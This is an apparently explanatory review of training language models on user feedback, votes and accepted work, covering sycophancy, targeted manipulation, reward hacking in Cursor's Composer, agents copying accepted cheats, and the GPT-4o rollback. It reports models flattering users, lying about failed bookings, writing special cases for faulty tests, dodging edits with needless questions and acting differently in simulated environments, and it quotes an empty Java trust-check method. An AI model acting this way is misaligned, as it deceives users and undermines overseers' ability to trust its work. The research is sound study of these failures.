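The four good runs' scores fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, while training on true outcomes still gave 62. These runs had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the true-outcome filter. Failures made up only 2–10% of the lessons, so they were not the obvious cause of the decline.

Kongsilp does not settle on a cause, because runs with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for 14 days. One possibility is repetition, which may have made the agent overfit to a few examples. The agent retrains each night on its most recent 40 to 50 lessons, so at two new lessons a day each one stays in the training set for about three weeks, compared with two or three nights at 20 a day. Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome filter to two lessons a day to test whether scarcity alone causes the fade.

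### Customers who cannot see the result

WebShop's simulated user has information on whether the purchase was right. In τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, success depends on changes to a database, but the customer sees only the conversation and so may thank the agent for cancelling a flight that is still booked.

The reader interpreted these thanks correctly, but about 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. For the 1.7-billion-parameter agent, only 47 of 232 accepted conversations had succeeded. After 30 days, this agent's success rate across three kinds of task had fallen from 23% to 4%. On airline tasks, which it practised every day, the rate fell from 25% to 2%. The smaller agent learned from the same proportion of failures, but its success rate fell only from 21% to 15%. Reading reactions more accurately could not solve this problem, because the customer did not know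 whether the task had succeeded.

Training on true outcomes also lowered the larger agent's overall score, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its correct lessons came from airline tasks, which were the easiest for it. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on telephone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. These results are only suggestive, because the tests were small and each filter had three runs. They do fit the earlier finding that filtering on success favours problems a model can already solve.

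### How closely failed lessons predict the outcome

Across the 97 two-week WebShop runs that learned anything, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that every run with a larger share of failures ended lower. Without the runs trained on true outcomes, it was −0.61. Part of the correlation is circular, because an agent that has already collapsed produces mostly failures, which then fill its lessons.

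Kongsilp's comparison of first nights avoids most of that problem, because all the agents started at about the same level. Of 20 runs that used a reaction reader, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that run never learned from anything. The first lessons matter so much because there are few of them. A developer could reduce the risk by having the model learn from a batch of verified outcomes before any user's reaction.

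### Why approval favours agreement

Even a user who can see the whole answer may approve of a wrong one because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. The assistants praised an essay more when the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned a correct answer when the user asked if they were sure.

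To see whether human feedback encourages this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and tone, then calculated which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, but no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

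In a second experiment, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote a persuasive answer endorsing each one. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored this answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still won 45% of the time. People also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because each false answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, but selection in a self-consuming loop produces the same kind of persuasive answer.

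The 2023 experiments did not settle whether selection makes sycophancy worse. Picking the best of up to 32 answers with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured, while some kinds increased during reinforcement learning. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition that decides the direction. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share p of the model's answers agree with it. After optimisation of strength t, that share changes by

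p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(t r) over the answers that agree, m₀ is the average over those that correct the user, Z is the average over all answers, and r is the reward. In the earlier model of retraining on users' picks from long lists, t is the number of rounds. The change is small if p is close to 0, so a language model with high confidence in the facts changes little.

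Because of the exponential, a few very popular answers can outweigh many unpopular ones. Suppose corrections have a reward of 0, nine tenths of the agreeing answers are clumsy flattery with a reward of −0.1, and the other tenth are charming, with a reward of 0.3. Agreeing answers are then less popular on average than corrections. If 30% of answers agree initially, the share falls to 29% after one round but reaches 50% after ten, when most of the agreeing answers are charming. A developer who measured sycophancy only after the first round would conclude that users' choices were reducing it.

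Shapira and colleagues then checked public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For about 30–40% of the questions, the average reward was higher for agreeing with the user than for correcting them. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that people who rate their own conversations reward agreement with a mistaken belief more than independent raters do, because they hold the belief themselves. The raters in the 2023 experiment on misconceptions were not the people who had stated them. If the conjecture is right, a product's thumbs-up data would favor such agreement more than paid annotators' ratings do, but Shapira and colleagues did not test it.

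*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in a real product. It used automated analysis to look for conversations on Claude.ai that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, and in others it wrote personal messages that users seem to have sent word for word. Among 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Users who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and the study mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. Still, the results show that a filter based on thumbs-up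 would keep such conversations at an above-average rate.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. To add this penalty to an approval filter, a developer needs a verifier that can identify which users' beliefs are false and which answers endorse them.

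### Manipulation of the most persuadable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a model can learn which users will reward harmful answers, which goes beyond the usual sycophancy of agreeing with whoever is asking. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had ordinary safety training, on ratings from another language model that played the users. In each round, the model talked to these simulated users, and KTO made the best-rated answers more probable and the worst-rated ones less so.

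The conversations covered four situations. In one, users in a therapy-style chat wanted approval for something harmful, such as taking drugs. In another, users asked the model to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and they could not see the error. The other two involved advice about risky choices and questions about politics. When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, play down risks and endorse extreme political views. Larger models, up to Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. In preliminary runs, a variant of expert iteration, a method closely related to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, gave similar results.

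Most real users would not reward such answers, so the researchers reduced the share of users in the therapy chats who rated harmful encouragement highly to 2%. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and still gave the others sensible advice. The same happened when other differences in background, rather than gullibility, set these users apart.

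A sensible majority therefore gives less protection than in Wei and Zhang's analysis, where all users draw on the same pool of answers. A chatbot can give the other 2% of users different answers without losing any approval from the 98%, as long as something in the conversation distinguishes the two groups.

In this experiment, ordinary safety training did not prevent a model from learning to manipulate people when feedback rewarded it. However, the users and their ratings were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice scenario was unrealistic, so the experiment does not show how often real products learn to do this.

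### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Mixing standard safety data into every round had little effect on the therapy chats, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The safety data did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which made a harmful model look safer.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This helped in several situations but did not solve the problem. In the therapy and political chats, the filter removed most of the overt harm, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather, which was harder for the filter to detect.

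Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the changes. A model trained with 2% persuadable users scored no worse than the original, because the test questions contained no sign that the user was persuadable. Judge models given conversations from the training scenarios detected the harm in the therapy and political chats, but often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice tasks. Outside evaluators usually wouldn't have those conversations, so the developer would need to run this kind of check.

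## Field evidence on votes at public answer sites

Everyone who visits a public answer site reads the same answers, so a writer cannot tailor flattery to each voter as a chatbot can. Many people can vote on one answer, and some know the subject better than the person who asked, so their combined judgement could be a better filter than one user's thumbs-up. But voters also see earlier votes and read the answers at the top of the page first.

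### What a vote threshold keeps

Developers were using votes to select training data years before ChatGPT. OpenAI needed web text to train GPT-2, but many web pages are unintelligible, and checking them by hand would have cost too much. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI collected only pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's count of net approval. A post starts at 1, so it needed at least two more upvotes than downvotes. After OpenAI removed duplicates and Wikipedia articles, the collection, called WebText, held about 8 million documents.

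Radford and colleagues treated karma as a rough sign that readers had found a page interesting, educational or funny, which is weak evidence that the page is accurate. The karma threshold also excludes good pages that no Reddit user posted, or that users posted only in groups too small to supply the votes.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of WebText. They found that 1% of its web domains supplied 75% of the documents, with large British and American news sites at the top. The study gives no comparable figure for the unfiltered web, where big sites also supply a large share, so it is unclear how much of this concentration comes from the votes.

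For GPT-3, OpenAI extended the influence of these votes to pages nobody had voted on. It trained a classifier to tell WebText, Wikipedia and books apart from ordinary web pages, then used it to choose more text. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was small. A doubling of local house prices added about one point out of 100, and all the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered more, with opinion articles about the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than articles about food.

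The filter gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. Votes only partly explain these results, because two thirds of the approved text in the reconstruction came from books and Wikipedia. But a model trained on popular pages had learned to detect their style and subjects, which did not help it identify accurate reporting.

### From votes to preference pairs

Votes can also supply millions of the paired comparisons that reward models learn from. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a study from Anthropic, used 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow, and 1.1 million from Reddit. It gave each Stack Exchange answer with a non-negative vote total a score of

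log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

The answer with the higher score is treated as the better one. Because the score uses a logarithm, going from 1 vote to 3 adds as much as going from 15 to 31. One person's acceptance therefore adds about as much as doubling everyone else's votes.

Earlier answers have more time to collect votes. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset, a collection of 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score, so longer exposure cannot explain why that comment won. The rule also excludes every pair in which the earlier comment won, including those in which it was better. According to the dataset's documentation, the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

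The largest test of what a model can learn from such votes comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. They tested each model on pairs of answers to questions in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, where one answer was verifiably right. The model trained on Stack Exchange votes picked the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 59.4% for Reddit, 57.7% for Quora and 50% for guessing. Votes therefore carry some information about correctness, but not much at this scale.

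Training on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs steadily improved a 72-billion-parameter model's results on these tests, but not a 1.5-billion-parameter model's. A large model can apparently find evidence of correctness in votes that a small one misses.

Voters also favoured longer answers, and the reward models exaggerated that preference. Early in training, the model's preference matched the voters' choice 82% of the time when they had chosen the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had chosen the shorter one. More data and larger models reduced the exaggeration but did not remove it. A developer who filters candidate answers with such a model may therefore select for length more strongly than the voters did.

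Stack Overflow markets its questions and answers to AI developers, partly by advertising users' "feedback signals". In its internal test, the open model MPT-30B gave perfect answers 32% of the time after fine-tuning on Stack Overflow data, compared with 14% after ordinary instruction tuning. Some of the test questions came from the same network of sites, and the comparison does not separate the value of the votes from the value of the text.

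### How early votes and page order affect the count

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured how much one vote influences the next. Their five-month experiment, which MIT News described in August 2013, covered 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit. The researchers gave some comments an artificial upvote or downvote at the start and left others alone.

An artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote a comment and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. An artificial downvote had no such lasting effect, because readers tended to correct it. Taylor (2013), in the *Science* paper on social influence bias, reports that the votes changed at least some readers' opinions, rather than only attracting people who upvote more often.

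A 25% difference is enough to create a false preference. If two equally good comments would each have earned 8 points, one lucky early vote could leave them at 10 and 8, and a preference dataset would record the first as better. The Stanford rule would not remove this pair if the lucky comment was posted later. Discarding pairs with similar scores would remove it, but would also remove many pairs that reflect small but genuine preferences.

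The effect appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in discussions of information technology, economics or general news. The information technology result is somewhat reassuring about programming sites, although commenting on technology news is different from judging code.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed in 2006 how much a song's existing popularity can influence later listeners' choices. Listeners in separate groups chose among the same unknown songs and could see how often others in their own group had downloaded each one. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the order of the others was hard to predict. If votes on answers behave the same way, a vote threshold will remove most terrible answers but will be poor at separating good ones from mediocre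 ones.

Page order has a similar effect. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that a slightly better position can raise an answer's chance of being chosen by up to 30%, compared with random order. Sites that put high-scoring answers first therefore give them a further advantage.

*The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) analysed five years of activity on 250 Stack Exchange sites. As the number of answers to a question grew, voters relied more on page order, each answer's length relative to the others, and whether the asker had accepted it. One possible reason is that less careful voters arrive later, when a question already has many answers.

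These crowded questions can dominate a preference dataset, because a question with 3 answers yields only 3 pairs, while one with 20 yields 190. Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*, a public collection of more than 10 million pairs, takes at most ten pairs from each question. This limits the weight of the questions on which voters seem least careful.

The effect of an author's reputation on votes is harder to isolate, because able people write better answers and also earn more reputation. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) looks for influences on reputation that are unrelated to ability. For example, a person who answers a question that happens to draw a large audience gains more reputation than an equally able person who answers one that few people see. Comparing the votes on their later answers can show how much reputation itself affects votes.

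### Insecure and outdated answers

Security is a demanding test of votes because insecure code often appears to work. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) checked Stack Overflow answers with Java security code that appeared in more than one place on the site. They labelled code insecure if it used weak encryption, fixed keys or other known bad practices.

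| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 785 | 644 |
| Average vote score | 5 | 14 |
| Average views | 18,713 | 36,508 |
| Accepted by the asker | 297 (38%) | 239 (37%) |

Acceptance was almost useless as a filter for security. Of the accepted answers, 55% were secure, the same share as in the whole sample. Votes favored insecure answers. Under Anthropic's formula, an answer with 14 votes scores 4 and one with 5 votes scores 3, so a reward model would be trained to rate the first more highly.

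The insecure answers had nearly three times the votes but about twice the views, so views explain only part of the gap. Age may explain more of it, because an old answer has had longer to collect votes and its encryption method may have become insecure since it was posted. The averages also cover answers to different questions, whereas a preference dataset compares answers to the same question.

The worst category was secure internet connections, where 70% of the answers were insecure. A typical problem is that a program refuses to connect because it cannot confirm the server's identity. The right solution is to install or correct the server's certificate. Many answers instead replaced the check with an empty method:

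```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) {
}
```

The method never rejects anything, so the error disappears and the program connects, even to an impostor. Someone who tries this fix sees it work and has good reason to vote for it. Fischer and colleagues cite earlier work that traced insecure code from Stack Overflow to 196,403 Android apps.

Experienced users' answers were only slightly more secure. Of 72 answers from users with at least 20,000 reputation points, 26 (36%) were insecure, compared with 45% of the whole sample. With so few answers, the difference could be due to chance.

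Votes can also keep an answer prominent after the software it describes has changed. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found about 52,000 answers that commenters had called obsolete, outdated or deprecated. A manual check of a sample suggested that the commenters were right about three quarters of the time.

Of the obsolete answers that Zhang and colleagues collected, 44.1% had the asker's acceptance mark. Only 20.5% of the obsolete answers were ever updated, and the researchers found no case in which the asker moved the mark to another answer. In 58.4% of cases, the comment calling the answer obsolete appeared within a day of the answer, so most of these answers were probably obsolete from the start. The study covers only answers that somebody had flagged, so it does not show how common obsolete answers are or whether they have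 more votes than others. But it suggests an easy way to improve a vote filter, which is to read the comments and set aside any answer that a commenter calls obsolete.

### Votes on model output

On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, a visitor asks a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators rank the models by these votes. Voters tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers, so the operators also publish a ranking that corrects for style.

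The correction works by estimating how much of a model's success its style can explain. Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to their reward models. The log-odds that the first of two answers wins are

αD + βZ

where D is the difference in quality, here the reward model's scores, and Z is the difference in style. Z covers length and the number of lists, headings and bold phrases. For length, it starts from the difference divided by the sum, so answers of 300 and 100 words give 0.5. Fitting α and β to the votes separates the two influences.

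Suppose one model beats another in 60% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If style accounts for 0.30 of that, the model would win about 53% of votes with style held equal.

When Wang and colleagues applied the correction, their results on Chatbot Arena votes changed substantially, but their results on a set of expert ratings hardly changed. Before the correction, extra training on Stack Exchange votes had made the larger models better at spotting errors but no better at predicting Chatbot Arena votes. One likely reason is that the models had come to rely less on style than the Arena's voters did.

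The correction has three limits as a way to clean training data. Longer answers are sometimes more thorough, so controlling for length can hide a real difference in quality. The formula adjusts the ranking but not the individual votes, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still trains on the voters' preference for length. It also covers only measurable features of style, so it would not adjust for flattery or false confidence.

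Private testing by companies is also disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that some companies had tested many private versions on the site, including 27 by Meta before the release of Llama 4, and could publish only the best result. The operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that submitting more versions for testing is not unfair to competitors. If 27 equally good versions had scores with a typical random error of 10 points, the top scorer would look about 20 points better than it was. Collecting fresh votes on the chosen version would remove this inflation. The same applies to training data, since an answer that beats many others on a few votes was probably lucky as well as good.

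### Sites where agents post and verify

Programmers now post far fewer questions on Stack Overflow, and in June 2026 the company opened a site for their AI agents. An agent that solves a problem usually loses what it learned when the session ends. Velosa (2026), in *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, describes a coding agent that spent 15 minutes on an outdated database connection method, although the solution had been in a public discussion for three weeks.

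Stack Overflow's announcement sets out how Stack Overflow for Agents is meant to work:

1. The agent searches the site before it starts trying solutions of its own.
2. If it finds nothing and then solves the problem, it drafts a post. This can be a record of one fix or a "blueprint", a design that others can reuse. If it remains stuck, it can post a question. Its human owner reviews the draft before publication.
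3. Another agent that tries the solution reports whether it worked as written, worked with changes or did not work, and under what conditions.
4. These reports accumulate beside the post, together with votes and replies, so later agents can see what has worked and where.

An agent earns reputation by verifying other agents' solutions, not by posting. Each agent acts under its owner's Stack Overflow account, which gives the owner a reason to supervise it. According to Velosa, the site gives verification reports more weight than votes.

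This is a better design for judging correctness than a vote count, because a report is supposed to follow an actual attempt. However, the report is still the agent's own account. Velosa points out that agents can wrongly believe they have succeeded, whereas AI companies can use test results from their own coding products. Rewarding verification may also encourage agents to file reports on solutions they have barely tried. Attaching a test log to each report would help with both problems.

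Several reports are much stronger evidence than one only if their errors are independent. Suppose half of all posted fixes are good, and an agent reports success for 95% of good fixes and 30% of bad ones. One positive report raises the chance that a fix is good to 76%, and three independent positive reports raise it to 97%. If all three agents run the same model and make the same mistakes, their three reports raise it only to 76%.

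Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, has a similar project called *cq* (2026). An agent queries a shared store before starting unfamiliar work, proposes new entries based on what it learns, and confirms other entries or marks them as out of date. According to InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own*, knowledge can be kept on one machine, shared within an organisation or added to a public "Global Commons". The code is open source, so an organisation can run its own store. At its launch, cq was a working prototype, and its methods for scoring trust were still ideas.

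Velosa reports that Stack Overflow's announcement of its agent site had a score of −48 on the company's discussion forum, and that all twelve replies were critical. Users objected that the site's posts lack the Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse ordinary Stack Overflow answers. They also noticed that the company's terms of service banned AI agents from using its platform, and asked how it would make money from visitors who do not look at advertisements.

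One possible answer is to sell the data. In its launch announcement, Stack Overflow recommends the site to AI companies as a source of real failures and fixes for fine-tuning, which would make the site's verification system a filter for training data. Programmers would then supervise agents without pay to produce material that might be available only to paying companies. Stack Overflow had not committed to such a plan when Velosa wrote. Its claims about accuracy and saved time come from the same announcement, which contains no measurements.

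### When agents copy an accepted cheat

All these systems assume that agents will learn good solutions from work that others have accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests what happens when the accepted work is a cheat, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty visible test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing special cases for the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. In most experiments, the agent could also open a shared record of its teammates' code. A script labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not.

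The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that Vaid used in the first 14 experiments. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest agent's warning in the team chat | 82% |
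| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The label had a large effect, and Vaid's main explanation is that agents read acceptance as permission. Another experiment supports this. When agents working alone were told, in one added sentence, that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do so. Among agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

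A third of the agents cheated even after the reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw, so permission cannot fully explain the cheating. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Any site that displays failed or disputed solutions beside good ones has this problem, even if it labels them accurately.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

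Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70% versus 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the notes did little to spread cheating to a different problem. But agents usually search a shared site for a solution to the same problem, and copying was strongest in that case.

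Vaid's tasks were unusual because no honest program could pass them, and most of the experiments started with a planted cheat, so the results do not show how often agents on a real site would post or copy one. The experiments do reveal a weakness in asking agents whether a solution worked. A cheat that satisfies a faulty test will satisfy it for every agent that tries, just as the empty security method lets every program connect. Each agent could honestly report success, and each report would add to the cheat's reputation.

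Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see, and giving warnings before acceptance, since they did much less good afterwards. The effect of a warning also depended on where it appeared. A warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18, while a note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect.

The agents in these experiments copied what was in their context, and their weights did not change. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if a developer trained on the shared record. *Countdown-Code* found that a model can learn to cheat when only 1% of its training examples are cheats, which suggests that even a few accepted cheats could matter.

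## Reports from products trained on their users' feedback

Stack Overflow for Agents opened without any published measurements, but several companies that train models on their users' reactions have reported results. Their users are real people with their own goals, whereas a researcher decides how simulated users behave. These companies can also run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version of a model and compare how the two perform. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference probably comes from the model rather than from differences between the two groups of users.

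These reports are harder to check than academic experiments. The companies keep their data private, choose which measures to publish, and often change several things between versions. Outsiders can't repeat the tests, and a test that lasts a week will miss any harm that takes longer to appear.

### Cursor's suggestions and coding agent

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, first trained on users' reactions with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

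0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training favours showing it only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and what follows it.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers benefited from having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss, but the figures are not evidence that the model wrote better code.

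Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, an agent that searches a codebase, edits files and runs commands. Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments, which can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano adds that the model sometimes detects that an environment is fake and behaves differently.

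In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a training cycle that uses real sessions instead:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' work with the current version of Composer.
2. It converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. It updates all the model's weights by reinforcement learning.
4. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become much worse.
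5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The short cycle helps because this kind of reinforcement learning works best on data from the version being trained. Users' reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them.

In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and latency fell by 10.3%. The post gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If the changes are relative and 10% of users sent a dissatisfied follow-up before, about 9.7% would do so afterwards. The shorter wait also makes the other two figures harder to interpret, because people may complain less when they get an answer sooner. An edit can also stay in the code because nobody has noticed a bug in it.

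The pre-release tests mainly catch regressions that a benchmark can measure. When it announced a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor said that existing benchmarks do not capture communication style well.

Training on live users cannot replace simulation. In a simulation, the model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times, and the developer can compare the attempts. A real user sees one attempt, and a bad one wastes that person's time. Cassano says the model must already be good before this training starts, because people will not use a bad model and so will not give feedback on it. He declined to say what the reward signal was.

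### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

The incentive alone can explain the broken calls, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Cursor had removed the broken calls from the data, so training made failed attempts at hard tasks less probable but not broken calls. The broken calls therefore gained part of the probability that the failed attempts lost. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and giving them a negative reward.

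The second problem was needless clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made asking worse than editing on a difficult task, and the share of replies with an edit fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

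The post does not give the new formula, but a small example shows what it has to do. Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, and a question scores 0. Asking then has the higher expected reward whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of success. If a question scores −0.4 instead, that threshold falls to 30%. Tab's reward has the same structure as the first case, but its zero for showing no suggestion is intentional because the user has not asked for one, whereas someone who gives an agent a job expects it to do the job.

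An agent can also improve a published measure by asking needless questions. Suppose users keep 90% of edits on 80 easy requests and 40% of edits on 20 hard ones, which is 80 of the 100 edits. If the agent instead replies to every hard request with a question, the share of edits that users keep rises from 80% to 90%, but the number they keep falls to 72. A developer who reports how often users keep edits should therefore also report how often the agent makes them.

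Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live product, because users who need working code will object, and each attempt then serves as a bug report. This is plausible for failures that users or engineers can see. Both of these hacks left obvious traces, but users would not complain about a hack that pleased them.

Cursor uses reinforcement learning. The broken-call problem would not arise in the same form in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because the filter removes both failed attempts and broken calls before training. The question problem would remain. A filter that keeps every reply without a complaint would fill the training set with questions, while one that keeps only lasting edits would remove them all, even when the request was ambiguous. The developer needs a separate way to judge replies that make no edits.

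Cursor's interaction data has since been used to train larger models. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* reports that Cursor and SpaceXAI built Grok 4.5 together, and that its training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data recording how developers and agents work together. The announcement does not explain how the companies selected this data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

After an update, GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

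OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used feedback, its memory of the user and more recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said these changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

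Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but small effects can add up. Suppose the combined reward favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 10 points, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 4. With any one change, the frank answer still leads by 6 points, but with all three, the flattering answer leads by 2, and further training then makes flattery more common.

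OpenAI's tests before release covered mathematics, coding, chat and safety, and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The A/B tests looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. These measures could not have exposed the sycophancy, even with more users, because agreeable behaviour scored well on them, just as it did on the new training signal.

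Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their concerns were mainly about its tone and style, and they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI chose to follow users' positive reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

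OpenAI then committed to treating behaviour problems such as deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers test some releases early. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training.

The two accounts are good evidence of how the release process failed, since a company has little reason to invent such a mistake, but weaker evidence of the cause. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the new reward, so the share of the sycophancy that came from thumbs-up ratings is unknown. OpenAI wrote in its first account that ratings were already part of its training, which suggests that the update increased their influence rather than introducing them.

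### Love reactions at Meta

Meta has published the comparison that is missing for GPT-4o, though with a different feedback signal. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, called a "love" reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and then trained a chatbot to earn more of them.

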